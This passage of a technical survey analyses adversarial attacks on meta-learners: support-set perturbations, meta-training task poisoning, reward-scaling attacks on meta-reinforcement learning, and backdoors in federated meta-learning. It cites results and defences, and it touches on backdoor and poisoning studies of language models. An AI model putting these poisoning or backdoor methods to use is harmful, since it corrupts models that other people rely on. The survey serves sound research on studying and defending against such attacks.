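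An attack on the support set of a prototypical network needs only first derivatives. In the formula of Snell and colleagues, a class's prototype is the mean of its K feature vectors. The derivative of that prototype with respect to one of the class's support images is therefore 1/K times the derivative of the feature network at that image, and the derivatives of the other prototypes are zero. For SNAIL, the support images are inputs to the network, so the attacker can backpropagate from the loss to their pixels in a single pass, as in a query attack.

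### Choosing which images to alter

Within the budget, the attacker must also choose which k images to change. With 25 support images and k = 10, there are 3,268,760 possible choices, and scoring each one properly requires a separate gradient search. Xu and colleagues choose greedily, adding in each round the image whose alteration raises the loss most. If the attacker tries every remaining image in every round, ten rounds take 25 + 24 + … + 16 = 205 trials.

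Anyone who implements the paper's algorithm has to replace an intersection sign with a set difference in the step that forms the set of images not yet chosen. As printed, the step intersects the support set with the images already chosen. This intersection is empty at the start, so the search would have no candidates.

A greedy search can miss images that do much more harm together than separately. Suppose that altering photograph a raises the loss by 3, altering b or c alone raises it by 2, altering a with either b or c raises it by 5, and altering b and c together raises it by 10. With k = 2, the greedy attacker takes a first and raises the loss by only 5. Agarwal and colleagues also search greedily, but they make three passes over the classes, so later passes can replace earlier choices. In one task with a single image per class, choosing a bad snail photograph lowered accuracy from 73.5%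 to 53.8%, adding a bad red pepper lowered it to 37%, and choosing bad images for all five classes lowered it to 2.9%. The researchers still describe the result as only a local optimum.

The same problem arises in research on language models. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies which fine-tuning examples an attacker should corrupt to plant a backdoor, and reports that random choices can substantially underestimate the worst-case risk. Scoring each example separately and adding up the scores doesn't fully solve the selection problem, and over-optimizing such a score can even reduce the attack's true success. The paper's method instead proposes whole sets, ranks them with a learned scorer and tests the most promising ones on the real model. Because adapting a few-shot learner takes so little compute, an attacker could run many more such tests, and Xu's greedy search may therefore fall some way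 short of the best choice.

### What the attack did to MAML

Xu and colleagues tested the non-targeted attack on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, which have 25 support images each. They set ε = 8/255 and averaged the results over 100 tasks. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | 1 image altered | 10 images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, one adaptation step | 63.3% | 48.2% | 16.2% |
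| MAML, ten adaptation steps | 66.5% | 56.6% | 22.8% |

The paper's main text gives the ten-step model's clean accuracy as 65.2%, which would make the drop with one altered image 8.6 points instead of 9.9.

Random noise on ten images left the one-step model at 62.2%, about a point below its clean accuracy. The damage from the attack therefore comes almost entirely from the direction of the changes. Adversarially altering one of the 25 images lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points, and altering nine more lowered it by another 32. With ten altered images, the model did worse than guessing, so it had learned something false about the classes.

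The ten-step model held up better, perhaps because more steps let the clean images correct some of the harm. The model may instead be no more robust, with a gradient that is harder for the attacker to follow because it passes through ten updates. The two accuracies can't separate these explanations, since both the greedy choice and the gradient search may fail to find the worst support set. Each figure in the table is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy that a stronger attacker with the same budget would leave.

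Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which clean accuracy was above 55%, presumably because an attack on a task that the learner already fails shows little. But the results then describe only tasks on which the learner works well, and these have more accuracy to lose. The share of excluded tasks could be large. Agarwal's MAML averaged 57.7% on the same kind of task, with a spread of 7.9 points. If the accuracies were normally distributed, a bit more than a third of tasks would fall below the cut-off. Xu's models may have had a different spread, but a paper that uses such a filter should report how many tasks it removed.

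The filter also hides the fact that Agarwal's worst unaltered images left MAML at 10.2% accuracy, lower than the 16.2% that ten altered images produced. The comparison is loose, because the search for the unaltered images used the labels of the evaluation queries and could replace all 25 images. Still, someone who can choose which genuine photographs the biologist receives may not need to alter any, and a definition based on a budget of k images and ε per pixel excludes that attack.

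These 2020 results are for small networks, but larger networks are also vulnerable. In 2022, Oldewage's group attacked Simple CNAPs, which uses the deeper ResNet-18 network. When the attacker altered a fifth of the images in each class, accuracy on new queries fell from 78.5% to 7.2% for types of aircraft and from 90.3% to 68.9% for handwritten digits. That attack allowed a somewhat larger ε and was optimised on queries, so the figures don't show whether Simple CNAPs is more or less fragile than MAML.

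### Direct and influence attacks

A targeted attacker must also choose which classes' photographs to alter. In what Xu and colleagues call a direct attack, the altered images belong to the target class, so the attacker changes wren photographs to make the classifier fail on wrens. In an influence attack, the attacker changes only photographs of the other species. This makes sense when the target class is hard to tamper with, for instance because the biologist took the wren photographs personally and downloaded the rest. The formal problem changes only in which images may be altered. All k altered images must have label c in a direct attack, and none may in an influence attack.

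Xu's group tested prototypical networks and SNAIL on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, and found that prototypical networks resist influence attacks. The averaging rule explains much of this resistance. Changing a robin photograph moves the robin prototype but not the wren prototype, and it doesn't alter the network that computes the features. With five photographs per class, the robin prototype moves only a fifth as far as the photograph's features do.

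That alone doesn't make the wrens safe, because each query is assigned to the nearest prototype, and wrens will be misclassified if the robin prototype comes close enough. The direction of movement also matters. Suppose the wren prototype and a typical wren are both at (0, 0), and the robin prototype is at (10, 0). In a direct attack, moving the wren prototype 11 units in almost any direction is enough, because the wren is then 11 units from its own prototype and 10 from the robins'. In an influence attack, the robin prototype has to move towards the wrens. If it moves 11 units sideways, to (10, 11), it ends up almost 15 units from the wren, which is still classified correctly. The influence attacker therefore has to move the robin prototype into a small region of feature space, which is a tighter constraint than moving the wren prototype away from the wrens.

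MAML has no such separation between classes. A robin photograph contributes to the update of every adapted weight, including those that compute the features of wrens, so an influence attack has many more ways to affect the target. In SNAIL, every later position can attend to the robin photograph, so the architecture itself does not protect any class from another class's images.

The resistance of prototypical networks may also be partly due to the dataset. Snell and colleagues report 99.7% accuracy on Omniglot for 5-way 5-shot tasks and 68.2% on miniImageNet. Classes that a model separates almost perfectly are probably far apart in feature space, and an influence attacker has to move a prototype most of that distance. The distance would be shorter between similar bird species. Agarwal's results are another reason for caution, since badly chosen but unaltered images reduced a prototypical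 network's accuracy from 70.6% to 9.5% on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks.

Tan and colleagues took the direct attack a step further by changing the order of moves. In Xu's problem, the other 20 photographs are fixed when the attacker sets to work. Tan's attacker alters all five images of the target class without knowing which other classes will appear beside them, and so maximises

the average, over random choices of the other classes and their images, of the loss on queries from class c.

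The attacker draws new companion classes and new queries at every gradient step, so the altered wren photographs should work in any task that contains wrens, whether the other birds are robins or owls. The same altered images caused high rates of misclassification in new tasks on all three learners that Tan's group tested. The perturbations worked less well when the attacker added them to different photographs of the target class. For the cross-attention network, altering only one of the five images also lowered the success rate.

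This version suits an attacker who uploads a few images to a public collection that many people later use to build their own tasks. One corrupted set of five images can spoil the wren predictions of everyone who picks it, even though θ never changes.

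## Stating an attack on the meta-training tasks

An attacker who corrupts a support set can see the result as soon as the model adapts, but one who corrupts the meta-training tasks has to wait for a whole meta-training run and then for somebody to adapt the finished model to a new task. The objective given earlier for this second attack includes both meta-training and adaptation, since the attacker chooses D′ but the loss is measured after adapting θ′ = M(D′) to new tasks.

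The attacker moves first, and the learner responds by minimising its loss on the corrupted tasks D′. The attacker cares about the loss on clean tasks that neither has seen yet.

Suppose each task is to estimate the wing length of one species. The learner starts from θ and adapts by moving halfway towards a single measurement s, so its estimate is φ = θ + ½(s − θ). With squared error, meta-training sets θ to the average wing length of the practice species. If all ten practice species have 10 cm wings, θ is 10. An attacker who replaces one of them with data for a 110 cm wing moves θ to 20. If a user then correctly measures a new species at 10 cm, the model answers 15. A second adaptation step would lower the answer to 12.5, so clean support data repair part of the damage, and more adaptation repairs more of it. But corrupting one task in ten can do unlimited damage to this learner, because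 a larger false value moves θ further. Entering 1,010 cm, for example, puts θ at 110 and the answer after one step at 60.

A sensible developer would discard a value as implausible as a ten-metre wing, so a useful analysis has to cover what an attacker can still achieve against a learner that checks for outliers.

### Replacing a fraction of the tasks

Kong and colleagues answered this for one simple family of tasks. Each task is a linear regression. An example is a list x of d numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and its label is y = β·x plus noise. The vector β is one of k candidates w₁, …, wₖ, which occur with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ and each have their own noise level. (Here k counts candidates, not altered photographs.) The meta-learner's θ consists of the candidates, their noise levels and their probabilities. Fewer than d examples from a task cannot determine β on their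 own, but a learner that knows the candidates needs only on the order of log k examples to work out which one a new task uses.

The adversary may inspect every example in the n practice tasks, choose up to αn of the tasks, delete all their examples and put arbitrary points in their place. The learner then receives the corrupted collection. In the notation used here, B(D) contains every collection that agrees with D on at least (1 − α)n tasks. There is no limit on the size of a change, no requirement that labels stay correct and no need to look inconspicuous. The adversary cannot touch the new task, and the learner's filtering step takes α as an input, so it knows the budget. (From here on, α is this fraction and no longer MAML's step size.)

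The learner can then estimate every candidate to within error ε, relative to that candidate's noise level, if α is at most of order ε/k, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the accuracy of the estimate, not a bound on pixel changes.

The factor of k arises because the attacker can aim all the corrupted tasks at one candidate. Suppose there are 100,000 tasks and ten equally likely candidates, so each candidate has about 10,000 tasks. Five corrupted tasks are 0.005% of the collection, but if the attacker aims all five at one candidate, they are 0.05% of the data about it. No method can estimate a regression more accurately than roughly the share of its data that an adversary controls, so the error for that candidate is of order 0.0005. In general the attacker controls a share αk of one candidate's tasks, so αk has to stay below ε, and no algorithm could tolerate much more corruption than this.

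The learner works in three steps, and each fails at its own level of corruption. The shares below assume equally likely, well-separated candidates and ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Step | What the learner does | Tolerated share of corrupted tasks | With k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace estimation | finds the few directions in which the candidates lie | 1/k⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clustering | groups the larger tasks and estimates each candidate roughly | 1/k | 1 in 10 |
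| Refinement | assigns many small tasks to the groups and estimates again | ε/k | ε/10 |

At the clustering step, an attacker who controls more than about 1/k of the tasks could delete every task that uses one candidate, leaving no data to learn that candidate from. Subspace estimation fails at a much smaller fraction. In that step, the learner multiplies each x by its label and finds the directions in which the resulting vectors spread out most, and a few very long vectors can change those directions. Kong's filter removes suspiciously long vectors and then puts some back, because the first pass also discards genuine ones. The best earlier filter tolerated corruption in only about 1/k⁸ of the tasks, or one in 100 million for k = 10. The main result assumes ε below 1/k³, which keeps ε/k below 1/k⁴, so the refinement step sets the limit.

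The guarantee also covers error on new tasks, which is what matters in a meta-training attack. When a new task has clean support data, the adapted model's expected squared error is at most (1 + ε²) times the unavoidable noise, plus an arbitrarily small term. With ε = 0.1, the attack can raise this error to at most about 1% above the noise.

That reassurance applies to one algorithm, which Kong's group designed to resist this adversary. They say a few outliers can make the predictions of an earlier method for the same problem arbitrarily bad. The theorem gives no figure for MAML or for any neural network trained on photographs. Its small values of α describe how much corruption the learner can tolerate at a chosen accuracy, so they don't mean that corrupting one task in 10,000 would ruin a real model.

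### Outlier tasks, deliberate or not

Few real collections of tasks come from a short list of candidates. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, let every task have its own β and assume only that the β's lie close to a common set of r directions in p-dimensional space. Of the T tasks, each with n examples, an unknown subset follows this pattern, and the rest may contain any data. The share of tasks outside the pattern is the contamination proportion, which plays the role of Kong's α.

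Tian's learners use the other tasks to help fit each one, but a penalty or a fallback lets them rely on a task's own data when the shared directions don't suit it. Learning each task alone gives an error of order √(p/n). For the better of the two methods under contamination, the corrupted tasks add a term of order α r^(3/2) √(p/n), and the total error is at most a constant times the single-task error. With p = 100, n = 400, r = 4 and α = 1%, and ignoring constants, learning alone gives an error of 0.5, and contamination adds 0.04 to the shared learner's error. When α reaches one task in eight, the added term equals 0.5 and sharing no longer helps. The strongest attack that Tian's group proved adds only about 0.002 at α = 1%, and nobody knows whether a better learner or a better attack would close this 20-fold gap.

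An attacker in this model can take away the benefit of learning from other tasks but can't do much more damage. For few-shot problems, however, training on a single task alone is nearly useless. In the same example, with five samples instead of 400, the single-task error is about 4.5, and the guarantee permits errors that large.

The outlier model also differs from Kong's setting in what the attacker may remove. Kong's adversary deletes genuine tasks to make room for its own, whereas the analysis of the outlier model requires the remaining honest tasks to still cover all r directions. An attacker who replaces only the practice tasks about water birds, but replaces all of them, may have violated that assumption rather than used up a budget. Tian's group is also concerned with the tasks in the collection, whereas a meta-training attack harms performance on later tasks.

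Huang, Feng and Ying (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, add a guarantee for a new target task. Their method does not need to know r or the contamination proportion, and it beat its competitors in experiments with up to 80% of tasks contaminated. This proportion can be so much higher than Kong's one in 10,000 because the learner has an easier job. It fits every task separately, collects the fitted vectors and keeps every direction whose strength exceeds a noise threshold. Corrupted tasks can add strong directions to the collection, but they cannot cancel a direction that the clean tasks already show. If the clean tasks use two directions and the corrupted ones add three others, a learner that keeps the strongest two may keep the wrong ones, while Huang's learner keeps all five and only has to fit a few extra coefficients.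 It still needs more examples per task than there are dimensions, so it cannot be used when each task has only a handful of photographs.

Huang's group says it does not distinguish between outlier, contaminated and attacked tasks. This does not weaken the theorem, since a bound that covers arbitrary data also covers malicious data. But the 80% figure comes from an experiment, which covers only the kind of contamination the experimenter generated, and a determined attacker might find a worse kind.

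### Corrupting rewards instead of tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a strategy, called its policy, by acting and receiving rewards. A task might be to reach a particular goal. The agent adapts to the task by trying its current policy a few times, and the feedback from those trials is its support set. In *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lei and Zhu (2022) study an attacker who tampers with this feedback during meta-training.

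Write Jᵢ(θ) for the expected total reward of policy θ in task i, and gᵢ(θ) for the gradient of that reward as estimated from sampled trials. The reinforcement-learning version of MAML adapts by a step uphill, φ = θ + η gᵢ(θ), where η is the step size. Meta-training looks for the θ that maximises

L(θ) = the average over tasks of Jᵢ(θ + η gᵢ(θ)).

The agent samples trials twice per practice task, once to compute the adaptation step and once to score the adapted policy. The attacker multiplies the rewards by a number δ, and because the estimated gradient is proportional to the rewards, it gets multiplied by δ as well. This gives three attacks:

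| Attack | Rewards the attacker scales | What the learner maximises without knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | those used for adapting | average of Jᵢ(θ + ηδ gᵢ(θ)) |
| Outer | those used for scoring | average of δ Jᵢ(θ + η gᵢ(θ)) |
| Combined | both | average of δ Jᵢ(θ + ηδ gᵢ(θ)) |

In each case the attacker picks δ from a bounded set to minimize L(θ\*), the performance of the resulting policy θ\* when it later adapts from uncorrupted rewards. Li and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower gives the best reply. Here the attacker is the leader, and the follower's reply is the entire meta-training run.

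The outer attack has a trivial solution, δ = −1, which makes the learner maximise −L(θ) and so train towards the worst possible policy. Positive values of δ have no effect, because multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which θ maximises it.

The inner attack multiplies the gradient by δ, which has the same effect as multiplying the step size by δ. Meta-training therefore produces a starting point suited to steps of size δη, but the learner takes steps of size η after deployment. If δ is negative, the starting point is suited to steps in the opposite direction. In one navigation example with a negative δ, the adapted agent searched the corner opposite its goal.

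The attacker sits between the simulator and the learner. It sees the sampled trials and the current policy, and can change rewards on their way to the learner, but has no access to the simulator or the learner's training procedure. It therefore can't measure L(θ\*), because every adaptation it observes uses corrupted rewards. Li's group replaces the true objective with one that the attacker can observe:

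minimise over δ, against a learner that maximises over θ: the average of Jᵢ(θ + ηδ gᵢ(θ)).

The attacker now tries to reduce performance during training. The two objectives are linked because performance after honest adaptation is at most the training performance plus a constant times |δ − 1|. Poor training performance therefore implies poor performance at deployment when δ is close to 1, but the bound is loose when δ is far from 1.

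In the intermittent version, the attacker waits until the policy has settled, adjusts δ by one gradient step, then repeats. In the persistent version, it adjusts δ after every policy update, using a tenth of the learner's learning rate. Under technical assumptions, both versions converge to a point where small changes to δ no longer improve the attack, though a much better attack may exist elsewhere.

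Li's group tested these attacks on two simulated problems. In the navigation task, a point moves towards a random goal in a square with sides of length 1, and its reward at each step is the negative squared distance to the goal. In Half-Cheetah, a running robot has to match a target speed. The table shows average total reward after one adaptation step using uncorrupted rewards. All values are negative, so closer to zero is better.

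| Problem | Attack | No attack | Intermittent | Persistent | Persistent, with robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | inner | −10.9 | −30.1 | −298.8 | −11.5 |
| Navigation | combined | −10.9 | −155.8 | −489.0 | −11.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | inner | −63.4 | −129.3 | −101.1 | −63.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | combined | −63.4 | −98.9 | −93.7 | no consistent success |

In the navigation task, an agent that stood still in the middle of the square for 100 steps would score about −17. A score of −299 means that the agent was typically about 1.7 units from its goal. No two points in the square are that far apart, so adaptation had sent the agent outside the square.

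It is harder to say how small a perturbation caused these losses. The paper calls the perturbations slight, but the persistent attack on navigation ended at δ values near −39. Rewards in that task are never positive, so a developer who plotted them would notice the problem at once. In Half-Cheetah the persistent attack ended at δ = 0.98 (inner) and 0.89 (combined), which a developer would probably not notice. But a 2% error in step size hardly seems enough to cause such losses, and δ may have taken more extreme values earlier in training. The reported spreads come from ten tests of a single trained policy, so they don't show how much the result would vary across training runs. All eight attacked Half-Cheetah policies, including four that adapted in two steps, did worse than their unattacked counterparts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the losses.

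The combined attack was weaker than the inner attack on Half-Cheetah, even though it corrupts more data. It must use the same δ for both sets of rewards, so the attacker can't leave the scoring rewards unchanged while corrupting the others. The usual rule that a joint attack does at least as much damage as either part therefore doesn't apply.

For the defence in the last column, the learner lowers its learning rate until it is ten times slower than the attacker. The attacker then reaches its best δ first, which effectively reverses the order of the game, and the learner looks for a policy that does well against the worst δ. This nearly restored normal performance in three of the four cases. The defence was less successful when the agent adapted in two steps. Robustly trained navigation policies scored −33.7 and −26.3, against −6.4 without an attack. The defence also requires the learner to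 be slower than the attacker, who sets its own pace and could presumably slow down too if it noticed the change. Li's group calls the method largely a heuristic.

Corrupting rewards can be an attack on the support set rather than on meta-training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an agent that has finished training and learns a new task from its recent experience. Poisoning its rewards at that point corrupts its support set and does not change θ.

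### The same formulas without an attacker

Two lines of research use nearly the same mathematics as an attack, but for the developer's own purposes, so a definition of an attack that lists only an objective would include them too.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, train a meta-learner against an adversary that makes difficult tasks more common:

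min over θ of [max over p′ of the average of L(A(θ, S), Q) over tasks drawn from p′], where p′ stays within a fixed distance of the original distribution p₀.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the learner moves first and the adversary responds, the reverse of the order in a meta-training attack. The adversary also can't falsify data. If each task is to fit a sine wave from five points, the adversary can make large-amplitude waves more frequent, but every point still lies on a real sine wave. The adversary is part of the training program, and the developer can switch it off.

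On the sine-wave problem, this training lowered MAML's average squared error from 0.499 to 0.459 on the original mix of tasks, and from 0.508 to 0.405 on the adversary's mix. The improvement of about 8% on the original mix is the fairer figure, because Wang and colleagues had trained their learner on the adversary's mix. That learner had a lower error on the adversary's mix than on the original one, so the tasks meant to be difficult were no longer difficult for it. Random noise in the support labels still raised its errors severely on the original mix, although they stayed below those of most competing methods.

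This kind of robustness may even make a learner easier to poison. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) takes a related approach, minimising the average loss on the part of the task distribution with the highest loss. Nonsense tasks planted by an attacker are likely to fall in that part, and the learner will then concentrate on them. In the wing-length example, nine species have 10 cm wings and the attacker's has 110 cm. Minimising the average loss gives θ = 20, but minimising the worst loss gives θ = 60. A user with a correct measurement of 10 cm then gets 35 cm instead of 15 cm. A developer who trains for difficult tasks therefore has to be confident that those tasks are genuine.

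The other use is deliberate sabotage by the model's owner. Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024), in *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*, want to release an image model that others can adapt to most categories but not to certain restricted ones, for example because of privacy. They start from a pre-trained model and adjust θ to minimise

the average over tasks of [loss on the other classes − loss on the restricted classes], both measured after adaptation.

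The minus sign has the same effect as δ = −1 in the outer reward attack, but only for the restricted classes. The first term preserves everything else, much as a stealthy attacker would want. Whether this is an attack depends on who does it and whether the users know, neither of which is in the formula.

The experiments show how much damage an attack can do through θ alone, when every support set is clean. Zheng and colleagues report how many points of accuracy the restricted classes lose for each point the other classes lose, measured at the stage of training where the others have lost about two points. For prototypical networks on ImageNet with five images per class, the ratio was 2.40, so the restricted classes lost only about five points. In a stronger example, accuracy on a group of devices fell from 92% to 66%, while accuracy on birds and dogs fell by no more than three points.

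They also tried making θ bad at the restricted classes directly, without simulating adaptation. On ImageNet with one image per class, this gave a ratio of 3.77 for prototypical networks, against 4.42 for the full method, and 8.65 against 8.85 for MetaOptNet. An attacker who can't simulate the victim's adaptation may therefore lose fairly little against such learners. The gap was wider when people fine-tuned CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, by ordinary gradient steps, with a ratio of 6.57 against 11.99 on CIFAR100.

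More clean data or longer training reduced the obstruction. For one group of ImageNet classes, the ratio for fine-tuned CLIP fell from 9.93 with five images per class to 2.82 with 20. Training four times as long on five images per class reduced it to 3.64. In the wing-length example, each further step on clean data likewise removed part of the error. A reported meta-training attack is therefore hard to interpret without the number of support examples and adaptation steps.

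Zheng's group had full control of θ, which most attackers would not have. A developer's training on D′ would have to produce a similarly damaged θ, and these experiments don't show that any realistic set of corrupted tasks would cause this.

### How much evidence there is

Leaving aside studies of planted triggers and dishonest participants in joint training, none of these works reports the obvious experiment of corrupting a known share of a few-shot image learner's meta-training tasks, training it as usual, and measuring its accuracy on new tasks with clean support sets. The theory covers linear models, and Li's experiments cover two small simulated control problems.

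The nearest recent work concerns instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of many tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) considers an attacker who can add examples to this data but can't change the existing ones, the training algorithm or the order of the data. The added examples all belong to one task that is absent from the clean data, and their responses contain text the attacker chose, such as a particular name. The attack needs no trigger, because the task itself brings out the planted text. The main experiments added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, or 1.0%, 2.9% or 4.8% of the total.

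Sun and colleagues use these models to test an audit. The auditor compares the fine-tuned model with its original version on 141 candidate tasks and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then looks for strings that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's. Across 216 poisoned models from two model families, detection closely tracked the attack's success, and the audit rarely flagged clean models. The audit seems unlikely to help against an attacker who only wants poor performance, since bad answers need not share any text.

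This is a meta-training attack in the sense that it changes θ and leaves the user's input clean. But the attack succeeds when the planted text appears on the same task that the attacker poisoned, and the user supplies no support set. Such success doesn't show whether the corruption harms the model's ability to learn a different task from clean examples, which is the main question for a meta-learner.

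Work on pre-training has a similar gap. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds gibberish or text that switches language to the training stream of small language models and measures how well they then predict clean text. It corrupts documents, which don't divide into support and query examples, and models that predict clean text less well may or may not also learn less well from examples in a prompt.

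Some evidence suggests that meta-learners cope well with accidental errors. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) found that MAML was more accurate than ordinary classifier training when the training labels contained noise. The noise mostly affected the last, task-specific layer, while the earlier layers stayed stable. This gives some reason for optimism about training tasks mislabelled by accident, but not about tasks chosen by an attacker, because random changes to support photographs barely hurt MAML while the changes that Xu's group optimised did severe damage.

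In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) reports that poisoning the data of a single task can lower accuracy on tasks learned before and after it. When the same model learned all the tasks together, the classes outside the poisoned task kept their accuracy. Meta-training also mixes its tasks, so a few corrupted ones may do less harm there than in a sequence. However, the classes that kept their accuracy had their own clean training data, while the classes in a new few-shot task have only their support set.

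## Backdoors planted at either stage

A backdoor is harder to notice than an attack that lowers accuracy, which shows up when accuracy is measured. The adapted model gives the attacker's answer only to inputs that carry the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph.

### The objective

Write t(x) for an input x with the trigger added, and c for the target class, the answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the corruption that minimises

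[average of ℓ(f(t(x); φ), c) over queries from classes other than c] + λ [average of ℓ(f(x; φ), y) over clean queries].

The first term is small when the model classifies robin photographs with the trigger as wrens, and the second is small when it classifies clean photographs correctly. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. As before, φ is A(θ′, S) for an attack through meta-training and A(θ, S′) for one through the support set. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) write the same goal for language models, but use probabilities instead of losses and weight the two terms equally.

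The two terms give two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of triggered queries from other classes that the adapted model labels c. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary queries, compared with that of an unattacked model. Both are needed, since a model that labels every query c has a success rate of 100% but low clean accuracy. Random guessing gives a success rate of 20% in a 5-way task.

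This goal is harder to reach through θ in a meta-learner. An ordinary classifier has a permanent output for each class, so an attacker can tie the trigger to that output. In a few-shot learner, output 3 may mean wrens for the biologist and a beetle species for the next user. The attacker has to make triggered images resemble wrens in the learner's features, and this works only when the victim's task includes wrens. If users choose five classes at random out of 64, a given class appears in about 8% of tasks. If an attacker prepares ten target classes, at least one appears in about 59% of tasks.

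The other obstacle is that the victim adapts on clean examples after the attacker has finished. In the wing-length example, each clean step removed part of the damage. Backdoors may survive adaptation better, because clean support photographs don't contain the trigger, so the support loss doesn't penalise wrong answers on photographs that do.

A support-set attacker has neither problem. The classes of the task are known by then, and adaptation is the step that installs the backdoor.

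### One malicious update among four participants

Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, tested whether a backdoor in θ survives adaptation. In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to participants, who each train it on their own private data and return the change in parameters. The server then adds a weighted combination of these changes to the model. The participants trained with Reptile, a relative of MAML that needs no second derivatives. Reptile trains a copy of the model on each practice task for a few steps, then moves θ a fraction of the way towards the average of the copies.

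The federation had four participants, one of them malicious, and the server used three per round. Honest participants first trained the model to its normal accuracy. The server then selected the attacker once. The attacker had trained a local model θₐ on poisoned tasks and sent 3(θₐ − θ), three times the true change. If the server weights the three updates equally, the factor of three cancels the averaging and effectively replaces the shared model with θₐ, plus a third of the honest updates.

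Every poisoned task included the target class, but some of the images under its label came from a different "backdoor class" and had a visual key added. On mini-ImageNet, the target was the arctic fox, and the backdoor images showed yawls, a kind of sailing boat. The other classes in each task were clean, to keep the model useful.

Chen and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, in which the honest participants had no correctly labelled images of the backdoor class, had them only during meta-training, or had them both in meta-training and in the support set when adapting. The table shows the share of keyed images that the adapted model assigned to the target class, first for the images the attacker trained on and then for held-out ones. The last column was measured after 50 more clean rounds for Omniglot and 100 for mini-ImageNet.

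| Dataset | Correctly labelled backdoor-class images | After the attack | After more clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | none | 78% / 77% | 50% / 50% |
| Omniglot | in meta-training | 92% / 83% | 50% / 50% |
| Omniglot | in meta-training and support set | 90% / 75% | 40% / 40% |
| mini-ImageNet | none | 74% / 55% | 68% / 48% |
| mini-ImageNet | in meta-training | 76% / 50% | 69% / 42% |
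| mini-ImageNet | in meta-training and support set | 65% / 32% | 55% / 25% |

The attack also met the second half of the objective on Omniglot, where accuracy on new classes stayed above 98%, compared with just over 99% before the attack. On mini-ImageNet, accuracy fell from about 60% to 50%, a drop that a participant who kept records would notice.

Correctly labelled yawls in the honest participants' meta-training data hardly weakened the backdoor. Correctly labelled yawls in the support set worked better, but the model still classified 25% of held-out keyed images as foxes, compared with about 10% before the attack. This fits the argument about the support loss. The correctly labelled yawls had no key, so they taught the model to recognize yawls without contradicting the rule that a yawl with the key is a fox.

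Longer adaptation didn't remove the backdoor either. With 500 adaptation steps instead of 50 and no backdoor-class images in the support set, the success rate stayed above 80% on Omniglot and at about 75% and 50% on mini-ImageNet. With such images in the support set, the 500 steps lowered the Omniglot success rate by about ten points.

Every test task included the target class, so these success rates are for a victim whose task contains it. The test tasks also came from the meta-training classes, and the honest participants had arctic foxes in their own data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can plant a backdoor for a target that the meta-learner has never seen. The rates would be far lower for a victim who picks classes at random, but a real attacker might know the victim. In a face recognition example from Chen's group, the attacker collects online photographs of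 a participant's friend and trains the model to identify impostors as that friend.

Chen, Babakniya and colleagues tested a backdoor on photographs of celebrities in *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, using a black cowboy hat as the trigger. Right after the attack, the model misidentified the man in the hat as the target person in 98% of the attacker's images and 90% of the held-out ones. Accuracy on new people stayed around 85%. After 100 training rounds without poisoning, the misidentification rates were still 73% and 67%. Giving the victim 15 clean photographs per person instead of five lowered the held-out rate only from 92% to 85%.

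The slow decline is unusual for federated backdoors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Traditional Threats* that later honest updates normally dilute a backdoor in a shared classifier until it fails, so they propose measuring its persistence. The backdoor in Chen's study may have declined slowly partly because the attacker trained for 50,000 episodes on Omniglot and 150,000 on mini-ImageNet, while an honest participant ran 1,000 or 100 per round.

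### Removing the decision layer

Chen's group proposed a defence that each participant can apply alone. The participant discards the shared model's final classification layer and mixes the remaining weights, which compute features, with random ones (30% shared, 70% random). It classifies each query by its similarity to the support examples, as in the matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues. Finally, it trains the feature weights and a few similarity weights on its own clean support set.

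The defence reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% on both datasets, the level of guessing, when the backdoor class was absent from the task. When the class was present, the rate fell to about 0% on Omniglot and 10% on mini-ImageNet. Omniglot accuracy stayed above 96%. On mini-ImageNet, accuracy on new classes fell from 60% to 50% after the attack and to about 35% with the defence, so the defence lowered accuracy more than the attack did. The defence was weaker on the celebrity photographs, where the attack still succeeded around 50% of the time and accuracy was about 70%.

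Much of the effect seems to come from the random weights. With the same 30/70 mixture but ordinary adaptation instead of similarity matching, the success rate fell to about 30% on mini-ImageNet. On the celebrity photographs it fell to between 20% and 30%, lower than with matching, but accuracy also dropped to about 60%. When Chen and colleagues kept 60% of the shared weights, the backdoor survived on Omniglot, and its success rate on the celebrity photographs was still about 90%. The right mixture therefore depends on the dataset, and a participant who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tune the mixture because they can't measure whether the backdoor is gone.

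Taking the median of the updates for each parameter, instead of their average, blocked the attack with only a minor loss of accuracy, because the tripled update always stood out. But the server has to see individual updates to compute the median, and others have shown that updates can reveal private training data, so many federated systems encrypt them. An attacker might also get past the median by sending smaller changes over many rounds, but would have to be selected more often.

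### A backdoor in 25 photographs

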